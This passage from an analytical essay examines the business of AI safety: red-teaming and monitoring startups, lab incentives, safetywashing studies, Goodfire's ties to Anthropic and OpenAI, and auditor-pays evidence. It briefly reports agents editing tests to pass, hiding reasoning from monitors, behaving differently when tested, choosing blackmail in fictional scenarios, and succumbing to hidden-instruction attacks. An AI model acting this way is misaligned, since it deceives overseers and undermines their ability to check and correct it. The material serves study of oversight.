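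Gray Swan has other ties to the companies it ranks. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, and on December 2 it added a credit to Meta on the cheating test. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model came first.

Gray Swan says that it pays for the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and follows a published policy on conflicts of interest. The results give little sign of favouritism towards partners such as Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's November contest. In a separate test, attackers who hid instructions in material that Nemotron read succeeded 94.3% of the time when they had 15 attempts. Google did badly on cheating, but its newest models were among the strongest against hidden instructions. Gray Swan's customer list isn't public, so readers can't tell whether labs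 that buy private evaluations do better in the public tests than those that don't. If they do, the reason could be innocent, because a lab can fix faults that a private evaluation finds.

### Monitoring agents at work

A red team tests an agent before something goes wrong, while a monitor checks the agent's real work. The monitor receives a transcript of the agent's instructions, messages, commands and results, sometimes with its written reasoning. Another AI model usually compares the transcript with a description of bad behaviour, such as editing a test to make it pass or opening files that the task doesn't require. If it finds a match, the software alerts the customer or blocks the action until a person approves it.

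Apollo Research's Watcher is a commercial product of this general type. Docent, from the nonprofit Transluce, is closer to a research instrument. A user loads a collection of transcripts and describes a behaviour in ordinary language, and an AI model finds the passages that seem to match. Docent is better suited to finding out why an agent failed many tasks than to stopping it during one. Transluce has made Docent open, so other researchers can examine the method and use it on their own transcripts. They can also use it to check a lab's account of its agents if the lab releases the transcripts.

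A buyer can use planted misbehaviour to measure how much a monitor catches, but false alarms matter just as much, because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and misbehave in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones will produce 90 true alarms and 999 false ones. Staff would read about twelve alerts for each real problem, and they might well stop reading carefully.

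Missed cases are harder to count in real use because nobody knows they are there. The US standards agency NIST has built a tool that searches transcripts for cheating on AI tests. People confirmed each case of successful cheating that the tool reported, but the agency warned that it could still have missed some, so the reported figures may be too low.

A fall in alerts is therefore difficult to interpret. In an OpenAI simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may behave better, as OpenAI's other alignment tests also suggested. But its reasoning is harder to monitor, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show. An outside monitor would face the same uncertainty but would have less incentive to conclude that the model had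 improved.

OpenAI built its own monitoring, which makes it harder for startups to sell monitoring to the company. A lab has skilled engineers, complete transcripts and access to its models' activations, so a startup has to offer something the lab can't easily make for itself, such as a crowd of 4,500 red-teamers or a result that outsiders will believe.

### A few large buyers or many small ones

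Companies that use AI are a larger and more varied market. Gray Swan sells them continuous red-teaming of their agents and a filter that checks each request and response against the customer's rules. The filter can sit between the customer's software and models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the customer can install it without the lab's help.

| Product | What labs can use it for | What other companies can use it for | Access required |
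|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (Goodfire) | Studying and retraining their own models | Improving specialist or open models, and scientific research | The model's weights and activations |
| Red-teaming (Gray Swan, Haize Labs) | Private tests before a release | Attacks on their own agents | Usually the ordinary interface; the lab's permission for unreleased models |
| Monitoring (Watcher, Docent) | Studying agents in training and internal use | Watching agents at work | Transcripts, though labs often show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning |

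None of these startups appears to publish what share of its revenue comes from labs. Suppose a startup has four lab contracts worth $2 million each and 100 business customers that pay $50,000 each. Its revenue is $13 million, and each lab supplies about 15% of it. In other professions, an auditor that relied on one client for that much of its revenue would often raise concerns about its independence. To reduce each lab's share to 10%, the startup would need 240 business customers instead of 100.

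Business customers also want different things from a report. A lab about to release a model may hope for a favorable one, while a bank choosing between two models has good reason to want to know the faults of both. A startup that earns most of its money from banks can risk annoying a lab, unless its work requires access to that lab's unreleased models.

But a company that sells protection benefits when its customers are afraid. Gray Swan's tracker informs the public about unsafe models, and it also advertises the need for Gray Swan's filter. As a startup sells more to users of AI, it has less reason to flatter the labs and more reason to exaggerate the danger. Exaggeration is probably easier to catch than flattery, because a lab that receives an unfair score can rerun the attacks and has a strong incentive to complain.

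## Which alignment work does the market pay for?

A profit-maximising company pays for alignment work when it expects the work to earn or save more than it costs. Alignment work can improve the product, since a coding agent that writes a real compiler is more useful than one that hands over a lookup table. It can also prevent incidents that anger customers and create legal liability. A bank will more readily buy a model with a good test record, many researchers prefer to join a lab they consider careful, and regulators may be more lenient with a company they trust.

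In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, doubted that such gains would be enough. In most industries, they wrote, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make safe products, but these reasons seemed weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Careful testing also takes time, which is expensive if the first company to release a product wins much of the market. They admitted that the first company may not have this advantage, since latecomers can learn from its mistakes.

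Buyers may know even less now. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 over two releases (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of harm to outsiders, in which people use a system to make fake sexual images of someone and little of the harm falls on the developer.

### A method the lab turns down

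Suppose a method for stopping agents from breaking into other companies' systems would cost an AI lab $10 million to develop. It would save the lab $6 million in expected losses and save outsiders $100 million. Society as a whole would gain $96 million, but the lab would lose $4 million, so it doesn't develop the method.

Liability could change the lab's decision. If the lab had to pay for a tenth of the harm to outsiders, the method would save it another $10 million, leaving it $6 million ahead. Any share above 4% would be enough. But victims have to trace the harm to the lab and win in court. If they succeed for only 2% of the harm, the method saves the lab $8 million in total, and the lab still declines to use it.

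Labs could also split the cost. If five labs would each save $6 million, each could pay $2 million and gain $4 million. But a lab that stays out and copies the published method gains the full $6 million. Askell and colleagues therefore say cooperation is more likely when companies trust each other and when a company loses little if its partners back out.

A single large customer may be able to persuade the lab to use the method. If a government agency offers a contract worth $5 million in profit on condition that the lab uses it, the lab's gain rises to $11 million. The agency doesn't need to care about outsiders, but it does need a way to check that the lab keeps its promise.

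Askell and colleagues treat a company that seeks only profit as a worst case, because the people who run and work for companies usually care whether their products hurt anyone.

Underinvestment is possible even when paying customers suffer the harm. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Only the firms pay when a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice. The provider decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

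c = a + b / N^β

where N is the effective amount of safety data behind its model, a is the cost with perfect training, b sets the size of the safety penalty, and β determines how quickly more data reduces it.

The provider recovers only the share of the benefit that it can bargain for. If $10 million of safety training would save its customers $16 million, and it can capture half of that through higher fees, it gets back only $8 million, so it doesn't do the training. Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes customer firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the provider may invest less. A legal minimum raises investment, but a strict one reduces profits and might drive the provider out of the market. The model leaves out catastrophes, but for everyday errors it suggests that startups selling protection may find more willing buyers among the companies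 that use AI than among the labs.

### When alignment was the product

Training on human feedback is the best example of alignment work that paid for itself. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in early 2022, people ranked several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. People preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Researchers had worried that this kind of training would weaken a model's other abilities, an "alignment tax", and OpenAI did see some loss. But a model that did what people asked was far easier to sell than one that continued their text, and ChatGPT used much the same method later that year.

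Instruction-following and reliability still sell, because customers notice when they are missing. But even full liability may not be enough to make a lab pay to prevent rare, severe failures. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion could spend $10 million to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, the same as in the earlier example. But the lab can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $5 million, and it would not spend the $10 million.

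Research on distant problems also brings in no revenue now, and if a lab publishes the results, its rivals get them free.

### Safetywashing

Some alignment work also makes models more useful, so a lab can present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how far this was possible. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, including mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score per model. (The score is the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models, here about 71%.) They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the order is identical and −100% if it is reversed. They counted anything under 40% as low. For comparison, they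 cite a correlation of about 82% between the maths sections of two American college entrance exams.

| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethical norms (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
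| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks (three tests) | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests closely tracked capability, so a lab could raise them by training a bigger model and then announce that the model was safer. Ren and colleagues attribute this safetywashing partly to public relations. They also blame researchers who present capability work as safety work to win grants, and a habit of counting whatever safety teams publish as safety research.

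A reader of their summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, objected that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the correlations might only reflect how the industry developed. A lab could also lower a test's correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the researchers agreed that the figures depend on which models are included and don't show causation, but defended them as a starting point for guessing which problems will persist as models improve.

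Later studies support part of the original finding. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. They asked a model a factual question neutrally, then gave it a reason to lie, for example by having it write a press statement. They counted a response as a lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answer. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. A truthfulness score that rises with model size is therefore poor evidence that a model will be honest under pressure.

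*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the sign of such correlations can be less stable than it looks. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge were more likely to choose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour). When the researchers widened the group to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, but the margin of error was too wide to establish a real change. Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety depending on who made them, which suggests, though it doesn't prove, that developers' choices matter. One of the tests they examined also has a more basic fault, since a program that answered "unsafe" to every question would have beaten five of the 21 models on its headline score.

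The tests also leave a lot out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only known risks defined in advance. Only two looked for unforeseen failures. A lab with excellent scores may have fixed only the problems that are easiest to write tests for.

If a property correlates strongly with capability, donors have a reason to put their money elsewhere, because labs already pay for capability and will probably improve the property anyway. A low correlation doesn't show that the market will neglect the property. Resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability, yet businesses pay companies such as Gray Swan to test and improve it.

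### Does a careful lab pull its rivals upward?

According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, Anthropic's founding argument had two parts. The first is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful companies build it, so careful companies should stay at the frontier. The second is that by competing on safety there, they will start a "race to the top" that leads their rivals to improve safety too. This competition works much like the buyer's requirement above. If one lab adopts the $10 million method and a rival stands to lose customers worth $5 million in profit, the rival has a reason to adopt it too.

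There is some evidence for this. The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* grants that customers get upset when models are unreliable, and that competition then pushes labs to fix them. It recalls a chief executive promising fixes on a Sunday, some of them for the same day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence so far on how well these work in the long run. A race to the top would produce shared measures, but so could pressure from governments.

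The argument is weaker for faults that customers can't see, such as a willingness to deceive the developer. It also seems weaker when safety means going slower. When OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Meta was speeding up, judging by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026). OpenAI's expensive pause did not immediately lead the other two to slow down, though this is not a clean test, because Anthropic may have been right about its own safeguards.

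Critics see a deeper conflict in the argument, because a lab that must stay at the frontier to influence its rivals also gives them a reason to hurry. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read an essay by Dario Amodei as affirming Anthropic's commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless. Defenders reply that a lab that drops out loses its influence. Anthropic has used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and a small research nonprofit could hardly have done so with the same effect.

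### The case for selling safety

Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, argues in *The case for AGI safety products* that some tools can both reduce extreme risks and make money. He published it alongside Apollo's announcement that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

Hobbhahn's case depends on what he calls transfer, or how much of the knowledge gained from building products for current AI carries over to later systems. He expects the first AI systems that can automate AI research to be built much like current ones, so a monitor that works on today's agents should teach its makers something useful about later ones. Some everyday problems also resemble the extreme ones. Access controls that stop a dishonest employee from stealing data might also stop a misaligned model, and businesses will pay for the first use. If too little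 knowledge carries over, Hobbhahn says, building a product is a distraction.

He also thinks safety research will need more money than donors can quickly supply. As AI systems take over more of the research, he expects an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on compute for it in 2026 or 2027. The upper figure is nearly three times the size of the Alignment Project. By comparison, Goodfire raised $150 million from investors in a single round.

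Estimates of the market's size are mostly guesswork. Hobbhahn compares the market to computer security, which he puts at 5% to 10% of IT spending. *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* offers a guess that a mid to high single-digit percentage of AI spending will go to risk and compliance. Much of that money would presumably go to privacy controls and paperwork. A founder at Andon Labs, a startup in the field, calls the present safety market "very small" but expects it to grow.

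Hobbhahn thinks that theoretical research and most AI governance work should stay out of companies, because neither has a clear product and market pressure would push them towards something that does. He also warns of "getting pulled sideways". A startup might begin by selling safety tests to labs, then discover that labs pay more for capability tests and for training tasks that make models more capable. Its founders could tell themselves that the extra income will fund safety work later, an excuse that is hard to recognise because it may be true.

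Kat Woods, quoted in *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, puts the objection more strongly, writing that for-profits "massively distort your incentives" because customers want their own lives to improve and mostly don't care whether a purchase helps the world. *AI safety needs startups* answers that too few safety companies have drifted from their missions to establish a pattern. That is fair, but most of these companies are young, and their investors have not yet had to choose between the mission and an exit.

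Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* welcomes investors seeking returns, but says, as critics do, that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to deal with existential threats from misaligned systems. Founders and critics differ mainly over how much a company learns about those threats while solving its customers' problems.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

An incident can make a lab pay for safety without any new law by raising the lab's estimate of its own losses. If the attack on Hugging Face had convinced the lab in the worked example that it stood to save $12 million instead of $6 million, the lab would have funded the method.

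OpenAI's monitoring system is good evidence of new spending, and The Next Web reports that the company will not bill customers for the extra computing. OpenAI also wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays", but gave no figure. It says it now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, but the cost of this change is not known.

Its promise to keep investing "aggressively" in alignment research is only a statement of intent, as is much of OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, which calls trustworthy models "essential to delivering better products". But the post also describes a feature with an obvious buyer. It lets OpenAI's safety systems look for patterns of serious abuse while customers with strict privacy rules keep control of their data.

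OpenAI took on these costs when, according to reports relayed by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, some shareholders were disappointed with its revenue growth and its quarterly operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Yicai also reported that some people online suspected the pause was marketing, or that labs might start citing safety to excuse training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish such pauses from ones made for safety, so this is another case of the safetywashing problem.

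The effect on startups is less clear. OpenAI built its own monitoring system, so its cost doesn't indicate how much labs spend on outside tools. Goodfire raised its $150 million round before the summer's incidents, so the round can't be a response to them. When Goodfire announced the round, it called alignment "nonnegotiable", but the results it advertised were fewer invented facts and a new class of biological markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Customers already had reasons to pay for both before any model escaped from a test.

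## Can a tool maker stay independent when a lab invests in it or tries to buy it?

Goodfire, the interpretability startup, has ties to two rival labs. Anthropic owns some of its shares. OpenAI talked about buying Goodfire in 2026, then made it one of the four outside assessors working on OpenAI's models. Goodfire's history is a good case for studying how a lab can harm a tool maker's independence by investing in it or taking it over.

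### Who owns Goodfire

Goodfire has raised $207 million in three rounds.

| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Investors that have also backed Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures |
| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Menlo, Lightspeed (and Anthropic itself invested) |
| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion | B Capital | Menlo, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt |

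Goodfire's connection with Anthropic began before Anthropic bought any shares. According to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), Menlo made its seed investment in Goodfire through the Anthology Fund, which it runs with Anthropic but finances itself. Anthropic first invested its own money in the Series A, and Menlo describes this as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Dario Amodei's reason, given in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, was that he thought working out the mechanisms inside models was among the best bets for making them understandable and steerable.

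Anthropic's investment was small. AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code* puts it at "just $1 million", or 2% of the round. Goodfire did not announce a valuation for the Series A, so the size of Anthropic's stake is not public. If the round's investors received a quarter of the company for their $50 million, Anthropic got 0.5%, which the Series B would have diluted to about 0.44%. In a $5 billion sale, that stake would bring in $22 million. Anthropic was worth almost 70,000 times as much when it listed on the stock market, so it has very little financial reason to care how Goodfire does.

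There is no sign that Anthropic has bought more shares since, though it may have. The Series B press release, carried in Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026), names five existing investors that took part. Anthropic is not one of them, but the full list of investors ends with "and others".

Neither company appears to have disclosed whether Anthropic has a board seat or information rights, which are contractual rights to see a company's accounts and sometimes its budget. A board seat would be unusual for an investor that supplied 2% of a round. Startups also commonly limit information rights to their larger shareholders and withhold trade secrets from competitors.

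Menlo is probably a more important channel for influence than Anthropic's own shares. Its partner Deedy Das joined Goodfire's board at the Series A. A director normally sees customer contracts, research plans and takeover offers that a small shareholder may not. Das owes a legal duty to Goodfire, and there is no sign that he has passed anything to Anthropic or favoured it. But if he was still on the board when OpenAI approached Goodfire, one of its directors worked for a firm with a large stake in OpenAI's main rival. It is not public whether he took part in deciding how to respond.

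Lightspeed has a similar conflict. It led Goodfire's seed round and later co-led Anthropic's $13 billion round at a valuation of $183 billion (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic was worth about eight times as much when it listed. If Lightspeed had put $1 billion into that round, its shares would have been worth about $8 billion at the listing, before any dilution, which is more than OpenAI reportedly considered paying for all of Goodfire.

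### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI became interested in Goodfire after its own models caused security breaches. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that leaders including Sam Altman spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to work out why the breaches had happened. An acquisition price of $5 billion would have been four times Goodfire's February valuation.

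The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the talks covered "a possible acquisition or partnership" and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata. Cammarata used to work at OpenAI, where Menlo credits him with starting the interpretability team alongside Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI would therefore have been paying partly for expertise it once had in-house.

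Goodfire turned down a buyer, reportedly because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). A company that has just done so has an obvious interest in giving that explanation. The acquisition was reportedly "explored", which could mean anything from a few conversations to a firm offer. If the offer was firm, refusing it was expensive, because the investors who paid $150 million in February could have had about $600 million by the end of the year.

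### Why independence was worth more than $5 billion

Selling to several developers is the most likely way for Goodfire to be worth more on its own than as part of a lab, because a lab has good reason not to let a rival's subsidiary look inside its models.

Scale AI, which prepared training data for several labs, lost business after Meta invested in it. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. The shares carried no votes, but Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went to work for Meta. Within days, news reports said that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI also confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale, though it said it had started earlier. The data a lab orders can reveal what it is working on, and the internals of an unreleased model would reveal much more.

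Suppose Goodfire expects five developers, including OpenAI, to become customers, each adding $1.5 billion to its value, for a total of $7.5 billion. If OpenAI bought Goodfire and the other four left, the business would be worth only $1.5 billion. Goodfire would sell only for more than $7.5 billion, so OpenAI would have to value having the team to itself at more than $6 billion for the purchase to be worthwhile.

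Goodfire therefore has a financial reason to stay independent only while offers are below its value as a separate company, and both amounts can change. Another serious escape could make OpenAI willing to pay far more for exclusive help. Goodfire's value as a separate company could also fall. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have their own interpretability teams, and if three of the five developers decided they didn't need a supplier, Goodfire would be worth $3 billion on its own, less than the $5 billion it had refused.

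Goodfire's legal form gives it some room to turn down a high bid. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) and Goodfire's *About Us* page both describe the company as a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company weigh its stated public purpose against the shareholders' financial interests, so they can refuse a bid because they think the sale would harm the public. But they could also accept it if they decided in good faith that Goodfire would do more for safety inside OpenAI. Under the law of Delaware, where most American startups incorporate, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so outsiders who relied on Goodfire's independence could not. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares.

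### Contractor or assessor?

In November 2026 Goodfire began working inside OpenAI. OpenAI says that all four assessors, including Goodfire, will "independently evaluate" alignment, safeguards and monitoring. But it describes a different kind of job for Goodfire, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in full. Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to monitor and debug training runs and help align the models. Their findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish "learnings and findings" as the work goes on.

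Mowshowitz wrote that this looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. He seems mostly right. Apollo has promised two public reports on its methods, conclusions and limits, including questions it couldn't answer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks and report to both the company and the public. OpenAI's description of Goodfire's role includes no commitment to a report on any particular question. If Goodfire found that a training run had taught a model to hide its aims, OpenAI's researchers would find out, but the public might not.

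Goodfire is mainly a supplier here, so its independence matters less. It isn't clear whether OpenAI pays Goodfire for the work, as "contract" would suggest. Someone who helps to fix a training run sometimes learns more than an inspector would, because they see what went wrong at each step, and Goodfire could publish what it learns. But if OpenAI later cited Goodfire's involvement as evidence that a model was safe, that would be self-review, because Goodfire would be vouching for a training run it had helped to repair.

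The failed takeover gives Goodfire a conflict of interest that the other three assessors don't appear to have. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). A deeper relationship might let METR, which has no shares to sell, see more records, but for Goodfire it could also mean a second bid. That possibility gives every employee who owns shares some reason to avoid embarrassing OpenAI. An employee with 0.1% of Goodfire, for example, could make up to $5 million from a $5 billion sale.

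Anthropic's stake gives Goodfire the opposite incentive, since a harsh report on OpenAI would help a shareholder's business. The two incentives can't be expected to cancel out. Readers could suspect that Goodfire hoped for another offer if the report was mild, or suspect Anthropic's influence if it was harsh. Either way, they would need to know how Goodfire had kept its owners and its possible buyer away from the findings.

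### What happened to startups that did sell

Goodfire is still independent, so evidence about the effects of a takeover has to come from other companies. Large security firms bought three makers of tools for testing and protecting AI systems. Cisco announced its purchase of Robust Intelligence in August 2024, Palo Alto Networks announced its purchase of Protect AI in April 2025, and Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera that September. In March 2026, OpenAI became an example of a lab buying a tool maker when it announced its purchase of Promptfoo, whose software runs test prompts and simulated attacks against models from many developers.

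A security firm that buys a tool maker usually wants to keep selling its tools. After buying Robust Intelligence, Cisco used its technology in AI Defense, a product for companies that use AI from any developer, so Cisco had no reason to turn away one lab's customers. The team also kept publishing. In January 2025, its researchers and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's model R1, and all 50 worked. They also published success rates for American models, including 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two months later, Cisco's venture arm took part in an Anthropic funding round, so a buyer that is not a lab can still own part of one.

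OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo into Frontier, its platform for companies that deploy AI agents, and said it expected to keep developing the open-source version. That mattered to OpenAI's rivals, because Anthropic had taught developers to use Promptfoo in a public course on testing prompts. The open-source licence lets anyone keep using, copying and changing the code already released, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to add new attacks, support a rival's next model or fix faults quickly. There seems to be no public record of whether other labs have stopped using the tool.

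Outside customers fared worse when labs bought two other companies, which made more general tools for AI developers. Neptune sold software for tracking and debugging training runs, which is similar to Goodfire's work at OpenAI but used different methods. When OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it was buying Neptune, the startup told its other customers that it would close its service within months. Humanloop, which sold tools for managing and evaluating prompts, shut its platform in September 2025 as its founders and much of its team joined Anthropic.

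These are only a few cases, and of the three companies bought by a lab, only Promptfoo specialised in safety testing. But the difference makes commercial sense. A security firm earns money by selling a testing tool to as many customers as possible. A lab may want the tool mainly for its own models, or may want the people who built it, and supporting outside customers takes up their time.

### Which of the dangers have evidence behind them?

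If a lab invests in a tool maker or buys it, other developers could lose the tool, the lab could learn its rivals' secrets, and the tool maker could shift its research towards the lab's needs and soften its findings.

The risk with the best evidence is that users lose the tool, because Neptune and Humanloop both closed their services to outsiders. That risk arises only if the company is taken over or at least most of its team leaves, so Anthropic's small stake in Goodfire doesn't create it. Open-source code would protect Goodfire's users less than it would protect Promptfoo's. Promptfoo sends test prompts, so users can point it at a new model with little effort. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features describes the activations of one model, so the autoencoders Goodfire has released for DeepSeek's R1 would be little use for studying a successor. Someone would have to train a new dictionary,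 and the people who know best how to do that might work for a rival.

There is good evidence that labs worry about leaked secrets, but no known case of a leak at an alignment startup. Google took the risk seriously enough that it reportedly planned to leave Scale AI. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly asked its investors not to back certain rivals, including Anthropic. There may be a real opportunity for leaks at Goodfire. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm, wrote in August 2025 that several frontier model developers used Goodfire's earlier platform, Ember, in their internal evaluations. Yet OpenAI has let an Anthropic-backed company work on its training runs, which suggests that it either thinks contracts and security controls can contain the risk or needed the help badly enough to accept it.

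Information can leak through what researchers remember, even if nobody copies a file. Suppose Goodfire learns at OpenAI that a certain kind of training makes models hide their reasoning. Its researchers can't forget this when they next advise another developer, and they may steer that developer away from the same mistake without mentioning OpenAI. This would be good for safety but might breach a contract. A strict rule against it would make each lab's discoveries harder to share, and the labs have little reason to consider that drawback when protecting their secrets.

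The evidence that buyers steer research is weaker. Contrary Research reported that Goodfire charged between $0.35 and $1.90 per million tokens for Ember and limited each customer to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that used the most expensive model nonstop at the full limit for a year would have paid about $50,000. By February 2026 Goodfire was looking for "a few select design partners" that wanted custom models, and it was putting more effort into training. A company with a few large partners will naturally study their problems first, and OpenAI's pilot directs Goodfire's researchers to OpenAI's training runs.

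Frontier training may be the right place for them, since a hidden fault could do the most damage there. Goodfire also hasn't become a service for one lab, because it still works with the Arc Institute and the Mayo Clinic on biology and medicine. The concern is research that no one will pay for. A frontier lab will pay to find out why its agents break into other companies' systems, but it has less reason to pay for a method that lets outsiders check its claims without its help. If a lab owned Goodfire, it could tell the team not to work on such a method. A minority shareholder would have to persuade the company, and a customer could only decline to pay.

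There seems to be no public evidence that Anthropic's investment or OpenAI's interest has led Goodfire to soften anything it has published. This isn't very reassuring, because most of Goodfire's public work on language models concerns open models, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and DeepSeek's R1. It has published little about the internals of Claude or GPT models that outsiders could check for favouritism, and they can't look inside those models to repeat the work. Cisco's results are slightly more encouraging, because Robust Intelligence's researchers kept publishing unflattering figures for several large developers after Cisco bought the company, though Cisco doesn't sell any of the models they ranked.

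## Does being paid by the inspected change what inspectors report?

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI assessors soften their reports to keep a lab's business. In other industries, organisations have hired and paid their own examiners for decades, an arrangement called "auditee pays". Evidence from pollution audits, credit ratings and company accounts suggests that this can bias reports badly, but doesn't always, and that the bias depends a lot on how easily someone else can check the reports.

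### What a harsh report costs

Suppose a lab pays an assessor $1 million a year and normally has a 90% chance of renewing the contract each year. A renewal is worth $10 million to the assessor, counting the $1 million fee for the coming year and an expected $9 million from later years. Before the lab decides, the assessor's expected future fees are therefore 90% of $10 million, or $9 million. (This ignores that money is worth less the later it arrives.) If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50%, expected fees fall to $5 million.

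That $4 million is 44% of expected income for an assessor with no other clients, but only 4.4% for one with ten equal clients, as long as the other nine don't react. If the report worried those nine and cut each one's chance of renewing next time to 80%, the total loss would be $13 million, or 14%.

The assessor also has a reputation to lose. Suppose it would lose every client if anyone found out that it had softened the report. An assessor with one client would then do better financially by reporting honestly if the chance of exposure were above 44%. With ten clients, the threshold falls to 4.4%. If the assessor would lose only half its business, these thresholds double to 89% and 8.9%. Reputation is therefore enough to keep an assessor honest when it has plenty of other business at stake and a fair chance of getting caught.

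Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model of credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. In the model, concern for its reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings when its reputation is good enough, partly because people will believe them.

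A reputation for leniency can also bring in work, since clients that choose their own assessor may prefer a lenient one. VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings?* distinguishes caring about reputation from caring about reliable ratings. An assessor that warns of a danger nobody else has seen may look incompetent if nothing happens for three years, even if the danger was real, so agreeing with everyone else may be safer for its reputation.

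### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly report from a private auditor. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

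The old system already had safeguards. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly selected 233 for new ones, which had four parts:

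- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
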